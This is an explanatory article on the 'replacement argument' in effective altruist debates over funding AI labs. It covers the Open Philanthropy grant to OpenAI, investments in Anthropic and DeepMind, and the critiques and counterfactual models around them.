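# The replacement argument in effective altruists' debates over funding AI labs

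## What was funded, and what the replacement argument says

The replacement argument is a defence that some philanthropists and investors give for funding the development of a technology they consider dangerous. It holds that if one funder had not paid for an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, others would have, so the funder's money changed little. The argument is part of a long dispute within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many people in the movement believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Funders associated with the movement nevertheless gave money to or invested in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Critics hold that this money brought the danger closer.

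### The funders and their money

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists him as a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and of the Future of Life Institute, which both work on threats to humanity as a whole. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, backed DeepMind early and sat on its board, and later led Anthropic's first large funding round. He put no money into OpenAI. His investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the shares, so his part in the company was smaller than some accounts imply.

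Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*). Good Ventures has no staff, so Open Philanthropy chose its grants. Open Philanthropy began as the foundation's giving vehicle and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with the couple, served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025). He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and now works at Anthropic.

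Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. He invested in Anthropic through FTX and his trading firm Alameda, according to the Blockworks article *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. The money did not come from the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, through which he gave to EA causes.

| Date | Lab | Funder | Sum | Form | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
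| Between 2010 and 2014 | DeepMind | Jaan Tallinn | Stake of about 1% | Investment, second and third rounds | Private, through a fund |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | Grant to a nonprofit, with a board seat | A grantmaking institution's |
| May 2021 | Anthropic | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz and others | $124 million for the whole round | Investment, Series A | Largely private individuals' |
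| 2022 | Anthropic | FTX and Alameda | $500 million | Investment in non-voting shares, Series B | Companies' |

The $124 million is the total for Anthropic's Series A, its first large round of outside investment, and not all of it came from people with ties to EA. Anthropic (2021) named Tallinn as lead investor, followed by James McClave, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt "and others". Matt Clifford, writing that week in Thoughts in Between's *TiB 167*, identified only Moskovitz and Tallinn as investors associated with the movement. FTX provided $500 million of the $580 million Series B, the second large round. Anthropic named Bankman-Fried as lead investor, and the other investors included his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, and Tallinn again.

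Sources disagree about when FTX paid. The American Bankruptcy Institute, citing a Wall Street Journal report, dates the investment to 2021. But Anthropic's announcement of the round refers to 2021 as a past year, and FTX collapsed before the end of 2022, so at least the announcement dates from 2022.

Grants and investments differ in ways that matter to the argument. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI $10 million a year in general support. In return, Open Philanthropy received a board seat but no shares, and it justified the grant mainly by the influence it expected to gain. If it had declined, OpenAI would have had to look for another donor or another kind of funding. Anthropic was selling shares, so it could turn to anyone hoping for a profit, a much larger group than donors. Unlike a donor, an investor may also get the money back with a gain and can then spend it on something else, including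 AI safety research.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic under his own name, and Open Philanthropy did not appear among the investors. Writers who cite the Series A as evidence that "Open Philanthropy funded Anthropic" are therefore wrong about the institution. But the same Facebook fortune funded both his Anthropic shares and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the replacement argument runs as follows.

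1. When the funder paid, other people were willing to supply the same sum on terms that the lab would have accepted.
2. Had the funder declined, those people would have paid, and about as soon.
3. With their money the lab would have done roughly what it did with the funder's.
4. Therefore the funder's money changed little.

As a defence against the charge of having done harm, it needs one more premise and a further conclusion.

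5. A funder answers only for the difference that their money made.
6. Therefore the funder answers for little of any harm that the lab does.

The first three premises are factual claims about what would have happened without the funding, and each can be false while the others are true. Premise 2 would be false, for example, if a lab's willing investors had needed another nine months to decide. Premise 3 would be false if the substitute funders had paid promptly but then pressed for an early product. Premise 5 is a moral claim, so evidence about funding rounds can't settle it.

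If a funder's money changed little, it did little good as well as little harm. A backer of Anthropic who relies on step 4 therefore cannot take credit for the safety research that the money paid for, unless they can point to something that the substitutes would have done differently. Pointing to such a difference means giving up premise 3 and making a different case.

The argument is also limited to the money. A well-known funder's endorsement may help a lab attract staff, allies and trust, and this could make a difference even if an unknown donor would have given the same amount.

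### Three claims that people run together

The claim that funding "changed little" can mean three things. The existence claim is that the lab would have been founded and survived without the funder. The growth claim is that it would have grown as fast, with the same staff and computing power, and had equally strong models at the same dates. The field claim is that AI as a whole would have advanced as fast, whatever happened to this lab.

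The existence claim can be true even when the growth claim is false. Suppose a new lab needs $40 million for staff and offices and $60 million for the computing power to train its first large model. An EA funder offers the full $100 million in January. Had she declined, a venture capital firm would have put in $40 million that same month and the other $60 million a year later, after seeing some results. The lab would have opened on the same day without her, so the existence claim is true. But the training run would have started a year later, so the growth claim is false. If someone asked the founders whether they could have started without her, they could truthfully say yes, but that answer wouldn't reveal the delay in training.

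Whether that year matters to the field depends on what other companies do. If a rival finishes an equally capable model in the spring anyway, the early start may barely speed up the field, and the field claim can be true even if the growth claim is false. If the lab's model is the one that persuades other companies to spend heavily, the whole industry also moves ahead by a good part of that year. Critics call this acceleration, meaning that advanced AI arrives earlier than it otherwise would.

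The dates in the table narrow the dispute. OpenAI had been running since 2015 when Open Philanthropy made its grant, Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind after the company's first round, and Anthropic already had about 40 employees when FTX bought in. The money clearly didn't create the lab in any of these cases, so the existence claim is only about whether the lab would have survived without it. Whether the lab would have got going at all is an open question only for Anthropic's Series A. In the other cases, showing that the lab would have existed anyway does little to defend the funding, and the defense depends mainly on how the money affected the lab's growth and the field.

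The same distinctions apply to the critics' claims. To show that a particular funder sped up AI, critics must show both that a lab it funded did so and that the lab would have been slower, smaller or absent without that funder's money.

### Where the reasoning came from

Effective altruists developed this reasoning for a different problem, choosing a career. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill asked which altruistic careers do the most good. In his example, a graduate named Sophie can work as a charity doctor for $50,000 a year or take a job that pays $150,000 and give away two thirds of it. As a charity doctor, she might save ten lives a week. But such jobs are competitive, and if she turned hers down, somebody nearly as good would take it and save perhaps nine, so her work would save only one additional life a week.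 Replaceability is the idea that the good a person does in a job shrinks once one subtracts what the next candidate would have done.

MacAskill then applied the idea to harm. Suppose Sophie's best-paid option is to work as an engineer at a petrochemical company whose emissions damage the climate. If she refuses, someone else will take the job and the emissions will continue. She would emit no more than that person, and perhaps less, since she cares about the damage and the typical applicant does not. Her donations would also help other people. On these assumptions, taking the job leaves nobody worse off and some people better off, so MacAskill concluded that the harm gives her no reason to refuse. Funders later gave a very similar defence, with an AI lab in place of the petrochemical company and an investor in place of the engineer.

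MacAskill held that the reasoning applies in full only if the person taking the job does no more harm than her replacement would. If she would do at least as much harm but to different people, as might happen in financial trading, he required the good done by her donations to be much greater than the harm. He refused to extend the argument to careers such as contract killing. He also discussed the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, who opposes chemical weapons and must decide whether to take a job making them, knowing that a more zealous chemist will take it if he declines. Williams thought that George's integrity gave him a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill agreed about George but argued that many people choosing a career have no such commitment at stake, or have one that rests on a mistake. A funder who believes that AI may kill everyone seems much more like George than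 like a graduate with no settled views about oil.

The paper's argument is also hard to carry over to lab funding because MacAskill did not think donors were replaceable. Sophie does more good by earning and giving because, if she kept her money, hardly anyone would give in her place. Jobs are replaceable in his account because other people are waiting to take them. The replacement argument therefore applies to lab funding only if other funders were waiting to provide the money, which has to be checked for each deal. A popular share offering may well have had such funders, but a grant to a nonprofit looks more like Sophie's donations, which MacAskill counted as almost wholly additional.

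Effective altruists had asked the question about money long before the labs became rich. The replaceability entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, also applies the idea to donations, where the question is whether someone else would have filled a charity's funding gap. The entry's reading list includes a 2013 discussion of this by Ben Kuhn.

The simple version of the argument has drawn doubts from the start. Benjamin Todd's 2012 thesis on replaceability, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the "Simple Analysis", which compares a worker only with the person who would otherwise have had the job. Todd pointed out that this person takes another job and displaces someone else, who does the same, so a proper account has to follow the whole chain. The same point applies to investment. Suppose the venture firm in the invented example was ready to invest the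 full $100 million in January, so that the growth claim is true. If the EA funder takes its place, the firm still has $100 million to invest. If it puts that money into a second AI lab, the first lab grows no faster than it would have, but the field as a whole has more to spend.

In 2015, 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, which Todd co-founded, publicly retreated from its earlier position in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. It still held that what counts is the difference a person makes, but rejected using that idea to dismiss direct harm. Replaceability shows only that someone's true impact is smaller than it appears, not how much smaller. If it is half, then "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". The organisation listed reasons why the reduction might be modest: the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the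 top candidate is often much better than the next, and the person displaced goes on to do something elsewhere.

It also gave moral reasons. Most ethical theories other than consequentialism, the view that only outcomes count, forbid shooting a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway. This directly contradicts premise 5. Even if only outcomes count, harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation or encourage others to do the same.

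80,000 Hours admitted that in its early days it had sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view" of replaceability and had used it as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs, and it apologised. This was almost two years before the OpenAI grant and six before Anthropic's Series A, so anyone close to the movement who later argued only that somebody else would have paid was using a form of the argument that its best-known popularisers had already withdrawn. 80,000 Hours advised people who still wanted to rely on replaceability to investigate the particular case in detail, for example by asking an employer what it would do if it could not hire them. For a funding round, that means finding out who else was ready to invest, how much, how soon and on what terms.

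## The case that the funding bought influence

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy justified its grant to OpenAI with the influence case, the claim that funding a lab gives the funder a say in the lab's safety and governance. It did not make the replacement argument, that its money changed little because somebody else would have provided it. The influence case is harder to establish, because the funder has to show that the lab acted differently because of the grant, rather than point to other willing funders.

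### The explanation of March 2017

Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the benefits of a partnership, above all the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would use his seat on OpenAI's board to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

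Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to organisations outside academia and government that were openly working towards transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy thought that such organisations would largely determine whether people could do useful safety research, how seriously others took the risks, and how policy debates went once transformative AI seemed near. In its view, only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified.

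If a grant is meant to buy influence, a lab's success in advancing AI counts in favour of funding it. Open Philanthropy said this fairly directly when it explained the unusual size of its grant to OpenAI. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A board seat at a lab that has fallen behind is worth little, so a funder who pays for influence has a reason to want the lab to stay ahead. This incentive is the arrangement's main drawback for anyone worried about speeding up AI development.

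OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. By Open Philanthropy's own description, most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy thought the $30 million would probably do good even without a board seat. It expected general support to be "likely beneficial on its own", though it did not argue for this separately.

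Open Philanthropy noted in its explanation that OpenAI had "significant sources of revenue" besides the grant. It was addressing its usual reluctance to provide too large a share of any organisation's budget. The remark looks like an early version of the replacement argument, but Open Philanthropy did not claim that the other sources would have supplied another $10 million a year if it had declined. Having other donors does not establish this, because they may not be ready to give more. People close to the grant did make that claim later.

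Open Philanthropy did not discuss in the body of its explanation whether the grant might make advanced AI arrive sooner. It came closest in describing an old disagreement with OpenAI about who should have access to AI, rather than when it would arrive. OpenAI had stressed distributing AI widely at its launch. Open Philanthropy thought that this might turn out to be right, but that labs might instead need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse and accidents. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it could not practically communicate all its thinking about the size of the grant, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody there had considered acceleration.

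Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it relied largely on its technical advisers' views to judge which labs met its conditions. It did not say how much these two advisers contributed, and it also consulted other labs and safety organisations, but some of its expert advice came from the grantee's own staff. Open Philanthropy counted its existing relationships with OpenAI as an advantage because they would help the two organisations communicate. Those relationships also make the value of the board seat harder to estimate, because Karnofsky could already discuss safety with two OpenAI researchers at home, and the grant bought only the additional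 influence he could have as a director.

### What the same circle had written about faster AI

The omission is more striking because Open Philanthropy had studied acceleration two years earlier. In 2015 Nick Beckstead wrote a post for Open Philanthropy, *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking*, about which technologies it would be good to speed up and which would add to the danger if they came sooner. He began with advanced AI. Karnofsky and Christiano both commented on his draft.

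Beckstead weighed two effects of advanced AI arriving sooner. People would have less time to make it safe, but safe advanced AI might also protect humanity from other threats, so having it earlier could shorten people's exposure to them.

Beckstead took his figures from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, with 5 percentage points from AI, leaving 14 for everything else. Beckstead spread those 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year, and assumed that safe advanced AI would make the other risks negligible. Getting AI a year sooner would then remove about 0.16 points of other risk. It would lower the total risk unless it raised the risk from AI by more than that amount, or about 3.3 percent of the original 5 points.

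Beckstead knew of no simple and reasonable way to model how much a speed-up would raise the risk from AI, so he left readers to supply their own figure and gave one example. In his example, 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, so each lost year of research adds an average of 0.125 percentage points to the risk. The speed-up removes 0.16 points of risk, so on these numbers it makes extinction slightly less likely.

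The result depends on the assumed ratio between the risk from AI and all other risks, and Beckstead also calculated the threshold for other ratios. If the two are equal, a rise of only 1.18 percent in the risk from AI cancels the benefit of a one-year speed-up. In his example, a lost year of research raises that risk by 2.5 percent, so the same speed-up would do harm. If AI is ten times as dangerous as everything else together, the threshold falls to 0.12 percent. Anyone who regards AI as by far the greatest threat would therefore conclude from the same model that the speed-up is harmful.

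Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's estimates and listed many weaknesses in the model. One was that AI can only protect people from dangers that come after it. If a dangerous form of manufacturing would arrive in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, bringing AI forward by five years would not reduce the manufacturing risk, because AI would already come first. He concluded that the net effect of faster progress on catastrophic risk "seems unclear", and added that Open Philanthropy generally presumed technological development to be good.

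In 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained why Open Philanthropy would make the subject a major priority. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, and believed that misuse or an accident could then cause a global catastrophe. Even so, he expected progress in AI to do more good than harm. He thought that government regulation at that time would probably be unhelpful or worse, partly because it might slow the development of systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks.

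Karnofsky worried that rapid and unexpected progress would leave society less time to prepare, and that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems might skimp on precautions. Both concerns bear on a decision to fund one of the two leading labs. But when he listed the ways a philanthropist could do harm in this field, he named exaggerated press coverage, premature regulation and the loss of AI researchers' goodwill, and did not mention adding to a race by funding one of the competitors.

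These two posts help explain why Open Philanthropy had no use for the replacement argument in 2017. Only a funder that concedes that what it funded may be harmful needs to argue that others would have paid for it anyway. Open Philanthropy's published view was that the effect of faster AI was uncertain and that AI progress in general was good. The replacement argument would also have conflicted with how it chose causes. One criterion was neglectedness, meaning that other funders were not already doing the work, and Karnofsky had assured readers that Open Philanthropy's planned activities would not duplicate theirs. He had also noted that Elon Musk was putting significant funding into OpenAI. Adding that OpenAI could easily replace the $30 million would have meant admitting that the grant failed the neglectedness criterion, unless the partnership made up for it.

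### Hoffman's objection

Within weeks, the blogger Ben Hoffman attacked that part of the case in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). Some people had called the seat a bargain because $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion they expected OpenAI to have. Hoffman replied that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have given up the seat for something else, most obviously validation. By becoming a major supporter, Open Philanthropy was publicly vouching for OpenAI as an AI safety venture, and by Hoffman's count it had given OpenAI more than all its other AI safety grantees combined.

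In the comments, Hoffman worried that the grant would mislead somebody who arrived a year later, wanted to help, and saw OpenAI among the safety organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. He expected people who had followed AI safety for years to make up their own minds about OpenAI, but the newcomer would take the grant as an endorsement. If the other safety organisations also depended on Open Philanthropy and had not spoken clearly about OpenAI's problems, the newcomer would take it as a consensus.

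A commenter who was friends with the person who mainly connected the two organisations asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, given that it had famous founders and was getting all the researchers it wanted. She suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for free because it valued his input, and had charged for it only to make it easier to refuse other organisations. Another commenter pointed out that donors had only pledged the $1 billion. OpenAI might have had far less in the bank, in which case $30 million could be a substantial share of its cash.

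Hoffman also objected to the second possibility. If the grant was large relative to OpenAI's real funds, he argued, Open Philanthropy was substantially enlarging an organisation that he believed would increase the risk from AI.

The replacement argument's first premise, that other donors were ready to give OpenAI the same sum, also counts against the grant. Even if the premise is true, those donors could not have supplied Open Philanthropy's reputation among people worried about AI, or Karnofsky's time. The easier the money was to replace, the more of the grant's effect, good or bad, came from that reputation and Karnofsky's involvement. Proving that OpenAI didn't need the money therefore answers the charge that the grant scaled up the lab, but makes the endorsement effect more important.

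Open Philanthropy may still have given little in return for the board seat. The money and the endorsement may both have been minor to OpenAI, while its board wanted Karnofsky's advice. Hoffman accepted that Karnofsky's time was probably valuable to OpenAI, but argued that OpenAI could have had his advice by inviting him to talk. He thought that asking for a donation as well suggested that visible support was a large part of the deal. That is a reasonable inference about motives, but it isn't evidence that anyone later joined or trusted OpenAI because of the grant. One commenter said that she knew of nobody who had reasoned that way, and Hoffman had no cases to offer because his worry was about the following year. His other objection depends on believing that OpenAI was making AI more dangerous, which Open Philanthropy did not believe.

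### Whether the influence materialised

Open Philanthropy had said it would review the partnership informally each year and more thoroughly after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. In the later review, it would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing risks from advanced AI, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was "tangibly helping" OpenAI to become one. It would also ask, among other things, whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. These were good tests because they separated the effect of the board seat from the merits of the lab.

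Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI ended in 2020. In *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, Magnuson (2022) said he had searched for the review without success and asked EA Forum readers whether it had ever appeared. The only answer did not point to one. Magnuson also found no later grants to OpenAI in Open Philanthropy's database. He inferred that the funder had not judged OpenAI a significant positive force, but called this speculation. The answer suggested instead that a further donation had become much less worthwhile because OpenAI had set up a limited-profit company in 2019 and could now raise money from investors.

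Open Philanthropy had written only that it planned to review the grant, and had not promised to publish the review. According to *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis 2018), it had at first tended to assume that it would conduct and publish an in-depth review of every grant, but was rethinking this as its early grants ended. The absence of a published review of the OpenAI grant is therefore only weak evidence that the findings were bad, but it leaves outsiders without the one document that might have shown what the seat achieved. This is a serious gap for the largest AI safety grant that Open Philanthropy had made by 2017, which was justified almost entirely by expected influence.

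In the EA Forum thread *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, a commenter sympathetic to the grant wrote that counterfactual influence on a board is hard to establish. The commenter described Karnofsky as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. This may well be accurate, and a director who keeps a subject on the agenda can matter a great deal without winning a recorded vote. But defenders of the grant can't count this influence as a proven benefit when nobody can say what it changed.

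In January 2023, Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and no longer on OpenAI's board. Asked about grants that might do harm in an interview that month, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he accepted the critics' main premise that, other things being equal, faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is "a bad thing". But he did not think it was "the only consideration". This was a change of emphasis from 2016, when he had counted a slowdown among the drawbacks of regulation.

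He then gave two reasons for not regretting the grant. The first concerned OpenAI as a whole, which he thought had set some important precedents and was probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than the company that would otherwise have been doing similar work. This resembles the replacement argument, but it is about labs rather than funders, and it requires the substitute to be worse. If a rival would have done the same work with less care, OpenAI's existence could be good for safety even though it made AI advance faster. He did not address whether such a rival would have appeared as early.

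His second reason was specific to the grant. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, not just to boost the organisation, and that this had been important and brought benefits. But he named no decision that had gone differently because he was on the board, so he was restating the hope of 2017 more than reporting a result. He did not say in this answer that OpenAI would have found the $30 million elsewhere.

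### The case for influence from inside a lab

By July 2025 Karnofsky was making the influence case for a different lab, Anthropic, as one of its employees. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that he had joined its technical staff about six months earlier. He advised the company on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. His wife had co-founded it, and Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called concern about this "totally legitimate". He said that money did not drive his decisions, but that he didn't expect people to believe him and that they should judge his arguments for themselves.

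Wiblin asked whether one more fairly responsible company would make much difference when others were reckless. Karnofsky described three ways it could. Anthropic could develop safety measures, make them cheap, and get other companies to adopt them. It could attract talented staff by behaving responsibly, which would push competitors to do the same. And it could publish what it learned about how powerful models behave, which would inform governments and the public whatever its competitors did. He thought a company could do all three much better if it had some of the most powerful or popular models. This strategy therefore requires a lab near the front of the race, as the 2017 grant did.

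His example of a measure that others might copy was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it harder for users to trick a model into giving dangerous help. He also mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. It had spread across the industry, but he acknowledged a dispute over whether it counted as safety work, since it also made the products more useful. Its spread is hard to count as a clear benefit of influence, because a technique that makes models both better behaved and easier to sell may also speed up the field.

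Wiblin's strongest challenge was that the least careful leading company might determine the outcome. If it built a system that escaped human control, Anthropic's precautions might not help, and a terrorist looking for advice on biological weapons could choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Karnofsky agreed that precautions at Anthropic alone would probably make little difference, and his case depended on other companies adopting them too. If the developers of most of the leading systems took reasonable precautions, he expected those systems to help contain the dangerous ones, much as police forces usually keep order although criminals face fewer constraints. He accepted that biological weapons might be an exception, because attack may be easier than defence.

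These arguments are about what could happen. They are more specific than anything in the 2017 explanation and put less weight on formal control. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he was less positive than before about unusual governance structures, which had once appealed to him partly because he saw few other solid ways to help. By then, OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove its chief executive. Karnofsky advised people to judge a company by its whole record rather than trust it because of a single governance mechanism or pledge. He declined to discuss what had happened at OpenAI, though he said he had opinions about it. As a former director, he could have given some of the best evidence on what the board seat had achieved.

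Karnofsky was also much less certain that any given effort to improve the long-term future through AI does good. Wiblin suggested that the odds of helping rather than harming might be 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were closer to 50-50, though still slightly favorable, because people overestimate how reliably their actions help. If he is right, a general expectation of good influence is a weak reason to accept a known downside. Funders would need evidence about the particular lab and what their involvement would change there.

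In the same interview, Karnofsky combined the influence case with a version of the replacement argument. He imagined everyone who shared his fears about AI quitting the companies and all work on making AI more capable. He expected progress to slow only slightly, mostly from the loss of safety-minded researchers, because the remaining competitors would "snap up all the investment and capital" and much of the talent. The two arguments are compatible as he used them, because he believed that investors can replace one another's money but that a company run by less worried people would behave differently.

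Karnofsky did not apply the same estimate to the period of the OpenAI grant. Wiblin suggested that the withdrawal of safety-minded people would have mattered more in 2019 or 2021, when there were few leading labs and their leaders were more worried about AI. Karnofsky agreed that ten years earlier it would have caused "a much bigger slowdown", though still a moderate one, but said a delay would have been less valuable then because people would not have done much with the extra time. By his account, safety-minded people were therefore harder to replace when Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI than in 2025. His estimates were also for the departure of everyone who thought as he did, a far larger change than one funder declining one grant.

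## The case that the money changed little

Around 2023, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, argued on the EA Forum that the grant had barely affected OpenAI's progress. Open Philanthropy had left out this defence in 2017. Moskovitz was commenting in a thread that asked how Open Philanthropy had used its seat on OpenAI's board, and he also credited Karnofsky with keeping safety on the agenda. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn made a similar argument about his investment in Anthropic.

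### Moskovitz on the OpenAI grant

Copies of the thread show the comments as anonymous, but Moskovitz's forum profile lists them. The profile runs from newest to oldest, and the comments appear above one in which he mentions that FTX's charitable fund is gone. He therefore wrote them after FTX collapsed in November 2022, probably no earlier than the first months of 2023. A copy of the profile from April 2024 includes them. He may have written them before or after OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He mentioned that attempt only in a later comment.

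The argument thus became public when the grant already needed defending. That doesn't make it false, and Moskovitz reviewed communications from 2016 and discussed the decision with Karnofsky before he wrote.

Moskovitz thought many critics wrongly believed that the grant had helped bring OpenAI into existence. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". Without the grant, he thought, OpenAI would most likely have had less time before it needed to raise more money. It would then have held its 2019 fundraising earlier, after also setting up earlier the for-profit company that made it possible. He thought the original donors might instead have committed more.

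The figure of zero is easy to accept because OpenAI was already running, but it applies only to the existence claim. Another commenter replied that critics usually imagined an OpenAI that moved more slowly because it had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors, rather than a world without OpenAI. This is the growth claim, and Moskovitz's two alternatives affect it differently. OpenAI's research could have gone on unchanged if the original donors had given another $30 million at the same time, whereas turning to investors would have made OpenAI a different kind of organisation earlier.

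### Why OpenAI gave up a board seat

The same commenter, who claimed no strong view of their own, asked why OpenAI had given Open Philanthropy a board seat if it could have raised the money on better terms. A seat looks like a large concession, so OpenAI's alternatives were presumably worse, and losing the grant would have slowed it down.

Moskovitz replied that OpenAI had given up little by granting the board seat. Young companies normally give seats to their major investors, he wrote, and want to be on good terms with both their investors and their board. He said Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join in, with "no worries if not", rather than trying to close a deal in order to avoid a worse one.

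The commenter asked whether this meant OpenAI would have found an investment about as desirable elsewhere, so that the grant had basically no effect on acceleration. Moskovitz said yes. He hoped Open Philanthropy had slowed things down by taking part, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped them up.

If Altman was as relaxed as Moskovitz remembered, OpenAI was probably not desperate for money in early 2017. This weakens the argument that OpenAI must have been short of cash to give up a board seat. It doesn't establish the first premise of the replacement argument, because a lab can feel comfortable without having another donor ready to give the same sum. Altman may also have been relaxed because he expected the research that the grant would help pay for to attract more money later.

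The comparison with young companies is also imperfect. A company's shareholders can usually outvote or replace a director, but OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shareholders, so its board had the final say over everything it did, and a seat was a share of that control. OpenAI may still have given up that share readily, because its founders liked Karnofsky or did not expect serious disagreements. If so, the seat's low price reflects the founders' expectations and is weak evidence of how easily they could have found $30 million.

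### Whether OpenAI would have lasted until Microsoft

Another commenter accepted that OpenAI would have started without the grant and that an earlier fundraising round was a reasonable guess, but had doubts about the two years after the grant. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI needed something impressive to show by then. Without the $30 million, it might have run out of money first. If OpenAI had become a for-profit company earlier, it would have had to compete with many other AI start-ups for investment, with weaker results to show.

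Moskovitz asked why the outcome had to be all or nothing, when OpenAI could have raised less money or accepted a lower valuation. The commenter answered that such research is messy and that money can partly make up for bad luck. Suppose OpenAI ran an expensive experiment in 2017 and got poor results. Its researchers would have to decide whether to abandon the approach or try again with different settings, and the decision might depend on how much money was left.

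The commenter compared the research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for an extremely impressive model. The commenter gave no further figures, but at that price a $30 million grant pays for 30 draws. The chance that all 30 fail is 0.99 to the 30th power, or about 74 percent, so the grant gives a lab with no other money about a 26 percent chance of success.

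A lab with other money gains less from 30 extra draws, because they matter only if all the draws it could already afford fail. If it could already afford N draws, and each draw has a 1% chance of success, the extra 30 raise its chance of at least one success by 0.99^N × (1 − 0.99^30).

| Other money the lab can spend | Chance of a winning ball without the grant | Chance with the grant | Gain in percentage points |
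|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.0% | 26.0 |
| $30 million | 26.0% | 45.3% | 19.3 |
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 |
| $300 million | 95.1% | 96.4% | 1.3 |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 |

The commenter acknowledged that the gain must be small if OpenAI had access to much more than $30 million. Moskovitz said OpenAI should "in theory" have been able to draw on the "up to $1B" promised by the original funders, including Elon Musk. If so, the grant made almost no difference. But the $1 billion was a pledge, as one of Hoffman's readers had noted in 2017, and nobody in the thread established how much of it OpenAI could have collected.

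Moskovitz's better reply, which didn't depend on the pledge, was that if the $30 million mattered, then without it OpenAI would have needed to raise only $30 million at the end of its runway, at any valuation, to keep going until it had a more impressive model. That would have taken a much less impressive result than persuading someone to invest $1 billion at that stage.

We can model his reply by adding lesser prizes to the urn. Suppose that 5 balls in every 100, including the winning one, are good enough to raise another $30 million. A lab that starts with $30 million makes 30 draws and has a 0.95^30, or about 21 percent, chance of drawing none of these balls. The lab needs the grant to continue only in that case. The grant then gives it a 26 percent chance of drawing a winning ball, so the gain over 60 draws is 21 percent of 26 percent, or about 5.6 percentage points. Without the possibility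 of a bridging round, the gain was 19.3 points. If 10 balls in 100 are good enough, the gain drops to 1.1 points, and if only 2 are, the gain is 14.2 points.

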